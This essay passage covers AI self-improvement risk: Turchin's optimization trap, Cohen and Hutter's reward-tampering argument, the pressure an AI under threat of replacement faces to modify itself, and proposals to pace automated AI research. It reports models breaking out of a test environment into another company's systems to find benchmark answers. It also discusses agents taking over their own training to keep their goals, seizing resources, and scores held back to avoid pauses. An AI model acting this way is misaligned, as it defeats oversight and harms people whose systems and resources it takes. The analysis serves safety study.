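The other is what Turchin calls the "optimization trap". The expected gains from self-improvement may be so large that a system never starts its task, or keeps changing itself until it breaks. Suppose a machine has 100 days to make paper clips, and each day it spends improving itself instead raises its daily output by 10%. It makes the most clips by improving itself for the first 89 days and working for the last 11. Without a deadline, it would always do better to improve itself for another day first, so it would never make a clip.

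If each day of self-improvement also carries a 1% chance of destroying the machine, it should still improve itself for 88 days to maximise the expected number of clips. This gives it a 59% chance of destroying itself before it starts work. A machine can therefore reason correctly about its goal and still probably destroy itself.

However, a machine in this trap could still spend its time acquiring computers, electricity and money to improve itself further, and it would compete with people for them even if it never made a paperclip. The harm from a crash also depends on when it happens. A crash in a laboratory is a nuisance, but Turchin points out that it would be catastrophic if the system already governed the world.

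### Why the survivors may still be dangerous

When a system breaks, developers restore the last working version, find the fault and try again. The Darwin Gödel Machine did much the same automatically by keeping earlier agents in its archive. Frequent crashes slow this process but don't end it, and each repair lets the next version go further.

Crashes also don't remove capable systems with the wrong goals. Suppose that of 100 reckless changes, 60 crash the system, 10 leave it capable but with different goals, and 30 do no harm. The developers notice and discard the 60 broken versions. There are still 10 systems with damaged goals, but they now make up 25% of the remaining 40, up from 10% before. If each attempt had even a 2% chance of producing a capable system with the wrong goals, 50 independent attempts would have a 64% chance of producing at least one.

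A fault in a system's goals is harder to detect than a loss of ability because it may not lower any score. Emergent misalignment shows that training can change how a model behaves towards people while the model still learns the intended skill. An AI that had lost some ability might also remain dangerous. Turchin points out that a system could be very good at writing code but too poor at understanding people to know what they want.

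Chasing a score doesn't always make a system passive either. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two models had broken out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI was testing their hacking skills on a benchmark called ExploitGym. According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, the models used an unknown software flaw to reach a machine with internet access, and concluded that Hugging Face might have the benchmark's solutions. They weren't modifying themselves, and OpenAI had reduced at least one model's tendency to refuse dangerous requests. But their search for a shortcut to a high score led them to break into another company's systems.

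A system too fragile to rewrite its core might still become dangerous through safer changes. Turchin counts about 30 ways for an AI to improve, such as gathering data, adding computers or writing new modules. If each only doubled the AI's power and the gains multiplied, it would become 2^30, or about a billion, times more powerful. Nobody has shown that these gains are independent, so the figure is little more than an illustration, but the AI could still gain a great deal from the safer changes.

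### Why a wireheaded agent might not be harmless

Whether wireheading makes an agent inert depends partly on whether the agent cares about future reward. Ring and Orseau's self-deceiving agent had nothing left to do but protect its code. *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) argues that a sufficiently advanced agent of this kind would threaten everyone.

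Cohen and Hutter explain why in The Conversation's *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback*. They imagine a box that displays a number between 0 and 1 to show how well the world is going. An agent sees the number through a camera and receives it as reward. The argument then has four steps:

1. Every reward so far has matched both the number on the box and the number the camera saw. The agent can't tell from experience which of them determines its reward.
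2. It can find out cheaply by putting a piece of paper with a different number in front of the camera.
3. Its reward matches the paper, so it learns that only what the camera sees matters.
4. From then on it tries to make sure that the camera sees a 1 forever.

The danger comes from the agent trying to keep the camera safe forever. A 99% chance of keeping it safe each year would give only a 37% chance over a century. A yearly chance of 99.9% would raise that to 90%, and 99.99% would raise it to 99%. More energy and stronger defences would always reduce the remaining risk from asteroids, cosmic rays or people who might interfere. Cohen and Hutter conclude that the agent would compete with us for all usable energy and, if it were powerful enough, would win.

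The argument depends on six assumptions, which Cohen examines in a later essay, *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*. Each could fail:

| Assumption | How it could fail |
|---|---|
| The agent is at least as good as people at forming hypotheses about its surroundings | It is good only at tasks that don't require this |
| It weighs the costs and benefits of learning more, and acts rationally on the result | It always plans for the worst case it considers plausible |
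| It has no strong built-in bias against the idea that the signal itself is what counts | It has only ever seen chessboards |
| It can test that idea cheaply | It cares only about the near future, so even a short test costs too much |
| It can probably tamper with its reward unless theory rules this out | Its makers seal it in a room with its operator until the task ends |
| It can beat people in a contest for control | No AI ever becomes that capable |

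Cohen thinks few developers would avoid these conditions by accident, because an agent that plans far ahead in the real world is so useful. He gives humanity at most a 61% chance of surviving if somebody builds human-level AI by 2070. Of this, 48 percentage points come from people actively preventing dangerous agents, 10 from the assumptions reliably failing, and 3 from nobody running such agents carelessly even if the law allows it. He describes these figures as deliberately optimistic, but they are one person's judgements. Anyone who doubts that future AIs will be built around reward could reasonably assign much more than 10 points to the assumptions failing.

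One reason for such doubt is Turner's argument that training doesn't usually produce agents that want reward. Cohen replies that some tasks require an agent to pursue reward deliberately. For example, an agent with 50 attempts to master a new video game has to work out what earns points and then do that. He thinks an agent that learned this strategy would use it elsewhere.

A reader commenting on the essay objects that an agent could deliberately seek a high score because it likes games or enjoys competing, without ultimately wanting reward. This seems right, so we can't tell what an agent wants from good performance alone. But the reader adds that an agent with almost any goal would have a reason to control whatever process updates its thinking. An agent that didn't care about reward might therefore still take over its own training to keep its goals from being changed, much as Omohundro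 expected.

Cohen and colleagues discuss several ways to build agents that wouldn't behave like this, though they have concerns about each. Developers could make the agent short-sighted or averse to risk, or train it to imitate people. They could also use quantilization, in which the agent chooses at random among the better actions a person might take instead of searching for the best one. Developers have to choose these methods beforehand. An agent that wireheaded itself by accident would be harmless only if it also happened to stop caring about the future.

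### Why pressure favours shortcuts

A self-improving AI would have good reasons to avoid ruining itself. Turchin distinguishes two ways it could improve. In "evolution", it makes small, fairly safe and predictable changes, such as learning more, adding computers or upgrading modules. In "revolution", it changes its architecture, goal system or main way of thinking, which brings most of the gains but may stop the AI or change what it wants. Turchin expects AIs to prefer evolution unless something threatens them.

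A simple comparison explains why a threat makes the difference. Turchin considers an AI that wants to take over the world, but the reasoning applies to any goal. Let p₁ be its chance of success without a radical change, p₂ its chance after a successful one, and p₃ the chance that the change doesn't ruin it. An AI that cares only about its chance of success should refuse the change if

p₁ > p₂ × p₃

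Suppose p₁ is 30%, p₂ is 90% and p₃ is 30%. The AI should refuse the change, because it would have a 27% chance of success with the change and 30% without it. If it then learns that its developers will soon replace it, p₁ might fall to 5%. The change is no safer than before, but the AI should now make it, even if its chance of surviving the change were as low as 6%.

Turchin also notes that an AI in a great hurry may not have time to prepare a revolution. It could still attempt one unprepared, which would be the most dangerous kind of shortcut. A young AI with little power would face the most pressure to take such risks, and Turchin expects many such attempts to fail. That gives people some protection, depending on how closely they watch and how many AIs try.

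AI companies face a similar choice. A company that tests thoroughly may expect to lose to one that doesn't, which lowers its p₁. In *Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 open letter, employees of the leading AI companies wrote that each company and country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down on its own.

A company also has less to lose than the machine does. If a change ruins the model, the company loses some time and money and returns to a backup, so that risk gives it little reason to be careful. Other people have more to fear from a change that leaves the model capable but gives it harmful goals. Much of that harm may fall on them rather than on the company, which therefore has too little incentive to prevent it.

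### Proposals to slow the process down

*Pacing the Frontier* (2026) asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the means to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. More than 1,100 people had signed it by the time it appeared, including OpenAI's chief scientist and several of Anthropic's co-founders. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, Zvi Mowshowitz points out that the signatories wanted governments to prepare for a slowdown, not to impose one immediately, and complains that many opponents ignored this distinction.

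OpenAI and Anthropic both welcomed the idea, according to *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (Gold, 2026). The signatories disagreed about how it should work. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who now works at Thinking Machines, wanted laboratories to start designing the tools voluntarily before the government became involved. According to The Decoder, Danny Sawyer of Google thought pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good. He signed because he preferred a plan to a panicked response in a crisis.

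*How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026) separates three claims in the letter: that companies are close to fully automating AI research, that doing so would be seriously risky, and that the option to pace development is a good response. Someone could accept the first two and reject the third, for example because they expected other countries to cheat.

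Chan and colleagues propose that governments place auditors inside AI companies and require reports on how much research is automated, how fast models are improving and whether AI makes high-stakes research decisions. They also suggest isolating AI research from the internet, preparing to shut down dangerous experiments, and developing ways to verify international agreements before anyone needs them.

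They also propose a speed limit on the growth of capabilities. Ord mentions this too, along with compulsory pauses when AI reaches certain levels of ability. To enforce either, regulators would need a measure of capability that people trust. METR's estimates of Anthropic's acceleration varied widely with the method of analysis, so a company could be well within a limit by one measure and far over it by another. A company might also hold back its models' scores to avoid a pause.
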